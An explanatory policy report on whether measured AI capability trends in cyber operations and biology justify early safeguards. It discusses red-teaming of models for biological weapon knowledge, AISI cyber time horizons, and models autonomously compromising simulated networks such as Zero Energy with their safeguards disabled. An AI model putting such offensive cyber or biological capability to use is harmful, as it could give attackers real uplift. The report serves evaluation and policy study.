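# Are AI capability trends in national security clear enough to justify acting early?

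## The question and the argument for acting first

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. They write software, answer expert-level questions in biology and chemistry, and work through long computer tasks with little supervision. Each of those abilities can also be of some help to someone trying to break into a hospital's network or grow a pathogen. Some developers, governments and researchers argue that safeguards must be in place before a model can give such a person serious help, because anyone who waits for proof will act too late. Others answer that the trends come from tests that may not predict harm, and that acting early has drawbacks. The two sides disagree about how clear a trend has to be before it justifies action.

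In the spring of 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to decide whether to act before the evidence was clear. In March, its staff judged in *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) that its models did not pose a substantially elevated risk to national security. In one small experiment, novices with access to a Claude model did somewhat better at planning to acquire a biological weapon than participants without one, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. Two months later, the company released Claude 4 with extra precautions. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) recounts that the company cited only a potential risk that the model would aid biological and nuclear threats. Several developers also released models with extra precautions that year after their tests could not rule out that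 the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The precautions were timely if the models did provide that help, but otherwise they burdened legitimate users without making anyone safer.

### Terms, and three kinds of mitigation

The national security domains are the fields in which misuse of AI could cause mass harm or weaken a state: cyber operations; biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological weapons; conventional weapons; and intelligence work. Misuse means a person, group or state deliberately using a model to cause harm, which is a separate problem from a model going wrong by itself.

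Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. A model that recites a virology textbook therefore gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Uplift also depends on what the user already knows, so an expert might gain nothing from a model that helps a novice. In 2025, OpenAI used the phrase "novice uplift" for help that would let people with limited scientific knowledge create dangerous weapons, and its head of safety systems told reporters that the company worried more about copies of threats that experts already know than about new ones (Fortune, 2025).

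A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government judges that a model needs stronger safeguards. Researchers often use the time horizon to describe how fast models approach such levels. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, such as 80%, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The doubling time is how long the time horizon takes to double. In a rough example from Bengio and colleagues, AI agents could reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks by late 2025, up from tasks of under ten minutes a year before. Growth of more than threefold in twelve months means a doubling time of less than eight months.

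An early mitigation is a protective measure begun before anyone has shown that models have the capability it guards against. The three kinds of mitigation differ mainly in who can put them in place.

Some safeguards apply to the model itself. The developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (separate programs that screen what goes in and comes out), limits who may use it, and protects the weights, the learned parameters that a thief could copy and run elsewhere. Access limits can be strict. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available because of the jump in its capabilities. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute quotes that decision to criticise the thinking behind it.

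Other mitigations make society more resilient without changing the model. The framework in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) includes having gene-synthesis companies screen DNA orders before shipping them, monitoring for new outbreaks, stockpiling protective equipment, and repairing or replacing vulnerable software. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* is a similar plan whose aims include detecting biological threats sooner.

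Anthropic proposes laws that would let governments block or deter the deployment of dangerous models, backed by fines tied to a company's global revenue. The laws would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, at companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending.

"Act early" covers several proposals with different risks. A classifier on one company's model doesn't affect a rival's model. Disease surveillance is useful even if the forecasts about AI turn out wrong, because outbreaks also happen without AI. A law binds companies that wouldn't act voluntarily, but it is the hardest of the three to reverse.

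### The argument in five premises

The argument for acting first is a chain, and a reader can accept some links while rejecting others.

1. Measured capability in the national security domains is rising fast. This is a matter of test results, and the results may differ a great deal between cyber operations and biology.
2. The rise will reach levels that give attackers serious help. Here the evidence has to cover two gaps, from a test score to harm in the world and from today's models to future ones. The record of earlier forecasts bears on the second.
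3. Mitigations take longer to build than the warning will last. Whether that holds depends on the lead time, from the decision to adopt a measure until it works, and on how much notice the trend gives before the arrival date, when some model first has the capability.
4. A capability that has spread cannot be recalled. The clearest case is an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. What remains open is how long a capability stays within a few controlled models before it becomes widely available.
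5. Being late costs more than being early. That calls for an estimate of both costs, and for some way of choosing a date when neither estimate is firm.

The first two premises establish that there is a danger, but not when it will arrive. The third makes acting urgent, because if a defence took a week to build and the warning lasted a year, it would be sensible to wait. The fourth rules out repairing the damage afterwards. Even together, these four don't justify a measure without the fifth, because an urgent measure can still do more harm than it prevents. The third and fifth have to be judged separately for each measure, since they could easily hold for gene-synthesis screening and fail for a ban on releasing a model.

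### How the developers made the case

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (July 2023) makes most of this argument. Biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours over six months red teaming the company's model, which means attacking it to find its weaknesses, by trying to get harmful biological information out of it. The model sometimes produced accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert level, though not often in most areas. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some previously impossible tasks possible. It judged both effects "likely small today, but growing relatively fast" and said the risks might become real in two to three years, a forecast specific enough to check later. It also reported that changes in training and classifier-based filters reduced the danger, and said there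 was a window for acting before the risks became acute.

The company understandably withheld the details of its findings as too sensitive, so outsiders could not check them. It expected capabilities to grow partly because larger models did better than smaller ones.

By October 2024 the request was directed at governments rather than laboratories. Anthropic's *The case for targeted regulation* urged them to act within eighteen months. In a year, models had gone from solving 1.96% of the real-world programming problems in a test called SWE-bench to solving 49%. On the hardest section of GPQA, a science test, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, compared with 81.2% for human experts. Neither test measures attacks, so the figures support the first premise much better than the second. The company conceded that the added help models gave over existing software and internet tools was still relatively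 small, though growing rapidly, and that it did not know when the real dangers would arrive. It still wanted to make the critical preparations "well in advance". It also argued that governments that delay may end up legislating in a panic, with rules that hamper progress and fail to prevent the harm. It answered the objection that regulation slows innovation by proposing that the burden rise only with measured capability, so that tests would quickly clear models that pose no catastrophic risk.

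Anthropic's March 2025 report is the most cautious in this sequence. It described "early warning" signs of rapid progress in cybersecurity and biology but found that the models were still below Anthropic's thresholds. It added that they were getting closer to the threshold that would require stronger safeguards, and that Anthropic was investing to have those safeguards ready in time. This is the most modest case for early mitigation, since it relies only on the time needed to prepare and doesn't claim that the danger had arrived. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* is blunter, stating that it would not be acceptable to "wait and see" whether a biological threat event occurs before deciding what level of safeguards is sufficient.

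In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for waiting was over. He wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become "undeniable" within a few months. His main example was Mythos Preview, which Anthropic said had found thousands of severe software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He now wanted mandatory third-party testing, modeled on aviation safety.

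The essay says he asked for less in 2023 and 2024 because nobody could tell what form the risks would take or how best to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have targeted the wrong things. He cites Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy, under which the company repeatedly saw fixed requirements of little value take up most of the compliance effort (95%, by his estimate), while some of the biggest risks were not covered at all. The company therefore backed measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. This account slightly simplifies the record, since the 2024 post also asked for regulation that would push companies towards safety practices good enough to prevent catastrophes. Still, he makes a large concession for a leading advocate of early action. He thinks that acting too early would have been a mistake, at least for binding law,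 and that it would be a mistake today to impose the even stricter controls that future models might need.

### The dilemma underneath

Amodei identifies his difficulty as the one David Collingridge, a scholar of technology and society, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control "has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to alter, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the harm from lead in petrol. Today everyone can see the harms, but changing the car means changing much else that has grown up around it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that part of the obstacle is political,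 because groups with an interest in keeping a technology gather around it.

Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless at the early stage, so he advised keeping options open and choosing whatever is easiest to correct later. Anthropic's early policy requests follow this advice almost exactly. But Croy (1996) points out in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that flexibility costs money, and that deciding how much to buy requires some forecast of how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. Croy argues that most technologies fall between ignorance and knowledge that comes too late, so people can predict their effects to some degree. This seems right, and it is why the quality of the capability trends matters so much. A company deciding whether to pay for stronger protection of its weights needs to know whether the danger is more likely to arrive in two years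 than in twenty, even if it can't know the exact date.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Models improve quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or even do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They take no side on policy. This dilemma is worse than Collingridge's in one respect. His regulator eventually learns the truth, though by then acting on it is expensive. With AI, a careful study of one model may appear when a stronger one is already on sale, so regulators may never catch up. Open-weight release also makes late control harder. Controlling the car late is expensive but possible, whereas a developer cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

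### The case for waiting

The argument for acting first fails if any one of its steps fails, and there is a serious objection to each. The first objection concerns the measurements. Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap": results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict a model's real-world usefulness or risk, and often seem to overstate its usefulness. Making a weapon also takes materials, equipment and practical skill, and Anthropic itself counted physical constraints, specialised equipment and human expertise among the barriers that remain as models improve. *How to solve AI biosecurity* recounts that in December 2024 a team from Stanford, MIT, Princeton and several companies reviewed the studies on AI and biological risk and found no immediate risk from current models. It also notes that by April 2025 OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching "high risk". This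 suggests that a finding about current models can become outdated within months, although OpenAI was assessing its own product.

*Against credulous AI hype* points out that Mythos Preview's rate of full success in one of Anthropic's tests fell to 4.4% once the company removed two particular bugs, and that an independent analysis found many of the same vulnerabilities with much smaller open models. If small downloadable models can find these flaws, Mythos is a smaller advance than Anthropic suggested, but the capability is also harder to control than the decision to restrict Mythos implies.

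Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress up to 2030 will stall, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically, and a rule written for one of those futures will fit the others badly. Amodei accepts the point, usually associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions about complicated trade-offs. Collingridge's dilemma also applies to the rules themselves. A premature regulation creates compliance departments, consultants and protected incumbents, and by the time its faults are plain it is hard to change. On this view, the right course is to keep measuring, publish the results, and hold back costly or binding measures until someone demonstrates uplift under realistic conditions. That is fairly close to what Anthropic says it believed about legislation in 2023 and 2024, though the two sides were further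 apart on safeguards for the models themselves.

Opponents also distrust the warnings because many of the loudest come from companies that sell AI. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) suggests that a frightening story may be the best advertising, and cites one that OpenAI published about GPT-4 without mentioning the human prompts and interventions involved. The New Republic's *The AI Giants’ Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* makes the charge in its title. In *The Real AI Threat Is the Bubble, Not the Apocalypse*, Scherer argues that policymakers are missing the danger of a speculative bubble and should be resisting industry hype. When Amodei published his essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute holds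 nearly the reverse, that talk of danger helps keep regulators away. The same statement can hardly have both effects, but a company could profit from either.

Amodei rejects the view that public worry about AI is a marketing problem and says people are worried because the risks are real. A more useful reply, in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that the laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, so they are often warning about progress that outsiders cannot observe. That may well be true, but accepting it requires trusting the laboratories' warnings, which the critics no longer do.

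A company with a motive to exaggerate may still be right, and its interests sometimes favour reassurance over alarm. A finding that a model falls below a danger threshold lets its developer sell it with fewer restrictions, and Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its red-team work "helps us move faster, not slower". If self-interest is a reason to discount the company's warnings, it is also a reason to discount its reassurances. Outside testing partly corrects for this. The US and UK governments' AI safety and security institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and the US National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Claude for knowledge relevant to nuclear and radiological risk. Those arrangements were voluntary, and the nuclear tests took place in a classified setting.

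## What the measurements show in cyber operations

Cyber operations are easier to test than most other national security domains. A researcher can let a model attack a simulated network and see whether the attack works, while a biology test has to stop well short of a weapon. The most useful public record comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines frontier models, sometimes before release. AISI has no model to sell, so its figures are less suspect than developers' warnings, although it depends on developers for access to unreleased models.

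### How AISI measures the pace

AISI's main measure of speed is a time horizon for cyber tasks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the method, which starts with a "narrow suite" of self-contained tasks. In each task, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI set the task lengths by timing cyber experts on over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. Those estimates could be too high or too low. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours.

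AISI then runs a model on the whole suite and estimates the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, that length was 16 minutes of an expert's time. This figure holds only for tasks like those in the suite. Human time is also only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model, since models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly and easily finish others that people find hard.

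Every model gets the same budget of 2.5 million tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per task. AISI knows that this low cap understates what the models can do. It keeps the cap because without one the best models succeed more than 80% of the time at every task length in the suite, so AISI can't calculate a time horizon, the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%. A fixed budget also lets AISI compare old models with new ones.

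Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the horizons of the models that were the most capable of their time. The horizon after *t* months is H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/D), where H₀ is the starting horizon and D is the doubling time. AISI calls the curve an imperfect model and says it is neither a prediction nor a law.

### Three readings in six months

In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. Whether AISI required success 50% or 80% of the time affected the length of the horizons but not their growth rate. AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published the following month, repeated the estimate. It also found, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*, that models succeeded at about half of apprentice-level cyber tasks, up from under 10% two years earlier. In 2025 a model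 also completed an expert-level task for the first time, one that could require a person to have up to ten years of experience.

By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth in a year. This estimate covers the period since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A fit that begins when progress sped up will give a shorter doubling time than one that includes slower years. Still, such a large revision within three months is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single estimate.

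Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had a restricted release, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later scored well above both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's longest tasks, each rated at eight hours or more, on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 did so on five of the six, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once AISI lifted the cap. Going from a 16-minute horizon to an eight-hour one requires nearly five doublings, which would take almost two years at the February rate, but Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview came out much closer together than that.

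AISI declined to announce a new doubling time based on two models, saying in May that it was unclear whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Other people tend to drop that caution when they use the figures. When the UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned of a "tipping point" in late 2026, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* traced his remarks to AISI's research and reported that the strongest models since February were "improving even faster". Two models above the earlier trend line are consistent with that claim, but they don't establish a faster trend.

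### How much the estimates can bear

The series is weakest at its upper end, which matters most for the newest models. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them. A larger set might include long tasks that models find much harder or much easier. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 score close to 100% on the six long tasks, so the suite can show that their horizons are long but can't put a firm upper limit on them. This is why AISI's error bars for both models extend far upwards.

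If AISI had overestimated how long every task takes a human expert by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time wouldn't change. Errors that grow with task length would change it. Suppose tasks rated at eight hours take an expert only four, while shorter tasks are rated correctly. The newest models' horizons would then be half as long as measured and the older models' would stay the same, so the true trend would be flatter than the measured one. Too few long tasks have been timed to rule out an error of that size.

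The curve is also based on a small number of models. When AISI left out one model at a time to test how much this mattered, the doubling time before Mythos Preview stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate doesn't depend much on any single model, but the test can't detect a problem with the tasks, which were the same each time.

The token cap probably has the opposite effect. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets. If so, a low fixed budget limits new models more than old ones, and the capped series understates the growth in ability as well as its level. None of these problems could plausibly turn the rise into a plateau, but they make it hard to defend a choice between a doubling time of four months and one of six.

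Some outside evidence comes from METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, a related but broader skill. AISI used METR's results for leading models since late 2024 to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months at 80% reliability, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Both figures are close to AISI's own 4.7 months. Because METR chose different tasks, the pace is unlikely to be an accident of the ones AISI chose. This is weaker evidence than a replication, because the two organisations test many of the same models, and a model that gets better at writing software may not get better at attacking it to the same degree.

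### From single tasks to whole networks

A real intruder has to do many things in sequence, so AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It had only two in May 2026, too few to calculate a time horizon from. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, which runs physical machinery. In both, the model starts with a foothold inside the network and faces no active defence. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the cap on its narrow suite, and found that performance would likely have kept improving with more tokens.

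In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives that version's success rate. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint (a saved version of the same model after further training), which had a higher success rate. AISI published the results for Zero Energy, a much harder range, on 1 December.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
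|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

With only ten attempts each, two equally capable versions of Mythos Preview would show a gap at least as wide as three successes against six on The Last Ones more than a third of the time. The stronger evidence that the newer checkpoint is more capable is that it completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. AISI concluded from this that a developer can noticeably change a model's dangerous abilities without releasing a new model. A government that tests only at launch could miss such a change.

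Results on ranges also tend to jump. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, a model gets one try at each, and success at one step doesn't affect the next. A model that succeeds at 90% of steps will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time, and one that succeeds at 99% will finish it about 72% of the time. Real attempts allow retries, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn near-certain failure into frequent success. It is therefore useful that AISI reports the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones as well as the full solves, although the full solve is what matters to an attacker.

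### Zero Energy

AISI intended its Zero Energy cyber range to remain a useful test as models improved. It spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's cyber defence agency, helped review the design. The range simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) explains that the main difference from The Last Ones is that the network has stronger security controls and no deliberate way through. The earlier ranges were built with a solution, but nobody knew of one for Zero Energy in advance.

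The models received a goal, administrative control over the research part of the network, and no hints about how to reach the goal. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range*, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

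Headlines focused on GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model usage (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Its median time was about three times as long, at 15.4 hours, with 73.1 million tokens used at a cost of $168. The older GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. Either cost is small compared with the wages of a skilled team. The cap on AISI's narrow suite is tight by comparison, at 2.5 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at the same price per token.

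Twelve successes in twelve runs are hard to reconcile with a true success rate below about 78%, so luck is unlikely to explain the result. The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the model-evaluation firm Irregular, compared it with GPT-6 Astra on short, separate challenges and found much smaller gaps. GPT-5.6 Sol already scored 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. This is roughly the expected pattern, because small improvements at each step compound over a long attack. The ability to complete a whole attack may therefore have arrived suddenly even though the underlying skills improved gradually.

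AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer", and Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, AISI said that progress during the year had exceeded its forecasts even though it kept raising them. GPT-6 Astra came out five months after AISI reported the first solution of The Last Ones, and had been in use for about two months when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The capability therefore probably existed for some time before anyone published a test that could detect it.

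### Caveats that cut both ways

Help Net Security notes that AISI's technical report spends a lot of space on caveats. Some concern test conditions that made the task easier than a real attack, and others concern conditions that made it harder.

The most important test conditions made the attack easier. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get from them. The network ran automated protection on its machines, but no security team was watching, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusion. A set of Windows protections, including one that guards stored credentials, was off because it worked badly with the software that simulated the network. The machines also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models only had to obtain one administrator credential, which is some way short of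 stealing a company's research or shutting the company down unnoticed.

A misconfigured router also gave the models access to internal systems that AISI had meant them to gain for themselves, although they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes AISI's admission that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise". Zero Energy is thus poor evidence that a model can break into a hardened network from outside. The error matters less for the comparison with The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, because the model started inside the network in those tests too. AISI plans to tighten the isolation and to test future models from both outside and inside the network.

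Other features made the test harder for the models. They had no internet access. The network was small and newly built, without the forgotten accounts and outdated machines that help intruders in most organisations, and it had no real users to deceive. It ran entirely on the company's own premises, which AISI calls unusual today. Cloud services would change the problem, but it isn't obvious whether they would make it easier or harder for the models. Better supporting software, a bigger budget or human guidance could each have improved the results. AISI regards the results as a minimum and thinks the models are probably more capable. It did not measure how much the models help human attackers, which matters most for misuse.

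The most important caveat is that Zero Energy had no defenders, so the skill it tested least was evasion, the ability to avoid detection. Evasion also barely improved between the two models in Irregular's comparison, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. An intruder that needs 15 hours and is easy to detect may do well in an unmonitored network but badly in a monitored one. Many real networks are closer to the unmonitored kind.

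The NCSC read the result in more or less this way. Its companion post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by deputy chief technology officer Peter Haigh, argues that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh cautioned that the test doesn't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he added that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. This is the judgement of an expert who knows how those networks are usually run, but nobody has tested it directly.

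### Real software and the word "hardened"

A model that does well in simulations may only have learned to beat simulations. Vulnerabilities in software that people actually use are a useful check, because the programmers who wrote it weren't setting a test. The best-known evidence of this kind is Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview found thousands of severe vulnerabilities, which is the company's own count. Automated searches can also produce false alarms and trivial bugs, so the number of flaws that the software's maintainers have reproduced and agreed are serious is a better measure than the number that a model reports. The objection in *Against credulous AI hype* about two particular bugs shows that a total can also mislead because a few flaws may account for most of the successes.

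Two other accounts suggest that the skill extends beyond AISI's simulations, although they concern different models. AISI says that cyber defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Irregular judged that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because it consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets.

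How far this capability extends depends partly on how new the flaws are. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. noze's commentary on the release, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored only 39% on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. If that second-hand figure is right, the perfect score greatly overstates how well the model handles unfamiliar flaws. The model may have done better on older flaws because they, or discussions of them, were in its training data. Even so, exploiting 39% of recent vulnerabilities would be a serious capability for an attacker who needs only one to work.

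The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's "Critical" rating for cybersecurity, the most consequential label in this field. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. OpenAI gives both Astra models this rating, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results support it. But Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

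The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Zero Energy provides evidence on the second condition, because the models received only a goal and devised their own route to it, but it provides little evidence on the first. There is no agreed scale for how "hardened" a target is. AISI's network followed many good practices but lacked a security team and some standard protections, and it evidently fell short of what Irregular calls fully hardened. Anyone who ties a safeguard to this threshold has to decide how well defended a target must be for a successful attack on it to count.

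### What AISI is prepared to conclude

AISI is confident that capability is rising, because it rose quickly across all the models, methods and independent data it examined. The length of cyber tasks that models can complete has doubled in months. This strongly supports the first premise of the case for acting early, at least in cyber operations. The speed is known only roughly, since doubling times between four and eight months correspond to anything from eightfold to less than threefold growth in a year.

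AISI also says its evidence does not show how the pace will change, when models will reach any particular capability threshold, or how well their abilities will carry over to defended systems in the real world. It wrote this in May, and Zero Energy has since filled those gaps only partly. The range is better secured than its predecessors but still lacks active defenders, which AISI has said it wants to add to its tests. As for the pace, models are close to the maximum score on the narrow suite, and a model beat Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. The range had taken five months to build, slightly longer than the doubling time AISI estimated in February. AISI was able to confirm OpenAI's claim about the Critical threshold once it had access to the models, but its forecast that no model released in 2026 would beat Zero Energy proved wrong before the year ended.

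## What the measurements show in biology, chemistry, nuclear and conventional weapons

Biology tests have to stop well short of a weapon, so researchers use substitutes. They give models exam questions about laboratory work, ask people to write plans with and without a model's help, or have people carry out harmless laboratory tasks that resemble dangerous ones. The results depend heavily on the method. Models overtook most human experts on the exam questions in early 2025. People who use a model tend to write better plans than people who don't, but the plans still contain errors that would make them fail. In the only large laboratory trial, novices with access to models completed the work no more often than novices with the internet alone. Much less public evidence exists for chemical, nuclear and conventional weapons than for biology.

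### What models know

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is the closest thing biology has to AISI's series of cyber results, because developers run it on one model after another. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, built it with the Center for AI Safety and released it in 2025. Each question describes an experiment, often with a picture, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. The questions cover knowledge that competent lab work requires but web searches rarely turn up, according to TakeoverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a page that tracks scores on the test. Experts wrote the questions and other experts reviewed them. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require an image.

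A test-taker sees between four and ten statements and has to pick out all the true ones. Random guessing would succeed about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% of the time with ten. Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, which is low partly because of the test conditions. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except a language model or a colleague (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of the virologists on questions from their own specialities, according to METR (2026). However, the virologists took this short exam alone, and in a real laboratory they could ask a colleague for help.

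Anthropic's models followed a similar path. Anthropic reported that by March 2025 they had gone from below the level of world-class virologists to comfortably above it within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year, scored 48%. Mythos Preview reached 57% in April 2026, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of that model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model). Scores have hardly moved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives 59% for Mythos 5, 55% for Opus 5 and 58% for Mythos 5.1. Gaps of this size mean little, because an older version of the testing software put Opus 5 ahead of Mythos 5, at 59% and 56%.

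Scores on this biology exam have not accelerated the way the cyber results have. Models may have stopped improving at virology questions, or they may be close to the highest score the exam allows, which would be below 100% if experts disagree about some answers or some pictures are unclear. The published scores don't show which explanation is right. In either case, the VCT has lost most of its value as a warning. Anthropic considers a score notable once it matches the experts' average, and its models passed that mark by early 2025.

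Anthropic's other automated tests of known biological threats have similar problems. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 the company considers notable, but models tested up to April had already scored between 0.79 and 1.00. The company plans to retire another test, on designing DNA that evades the screening of orders, because it doubts the scores show whether the designs would work biologically.

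These exams matter because they make up so much of the public record. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of the published biological evaluations at Anthropic, 50% at OpenAI and 80% at Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also notes that only such tests allow easy numerical comparison over time and between companies.

Uplift depends on what a user gets out of a model, which the model's own exam score doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues, who mostly work at SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers, measured uplift with 57 novices and eight sets of computer-based biology tasks. Ten participants without a science background did written and multiple-choice tasks for two months, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one long task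 each. With models, the novices were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On the VCT, their score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%.

That is slightly better than the experts' average, and novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the comparison favors the novices, who had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, while the experts had at most half an hour per question. The written results also depend on only ten people. The study's more useful finding is that the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so some of the models' knowledge did not reach the users. Safeguards were not the main obstacle, because 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they wanted.

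### Plans on paper

A planning study asks people to describe how they would do something dangerous, and experts grade the descriptions. OpenAI and the research institute RAND published early studies of this kind at the start of 2024 and found little or no benefit from the models of the time.

Anthropic later ran its own trials. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, describes one in which participants had up to two days to draft a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Each group had eight to ten members, recruited through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. With so few people in each group, one unusually able participant could change the average substantially.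 Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift in Anthropic's trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 as notable, and say it contributed to the stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. The institute listed no comparable trial for the six other developers it examined, so most of the later evidence of this kind comes from one company.

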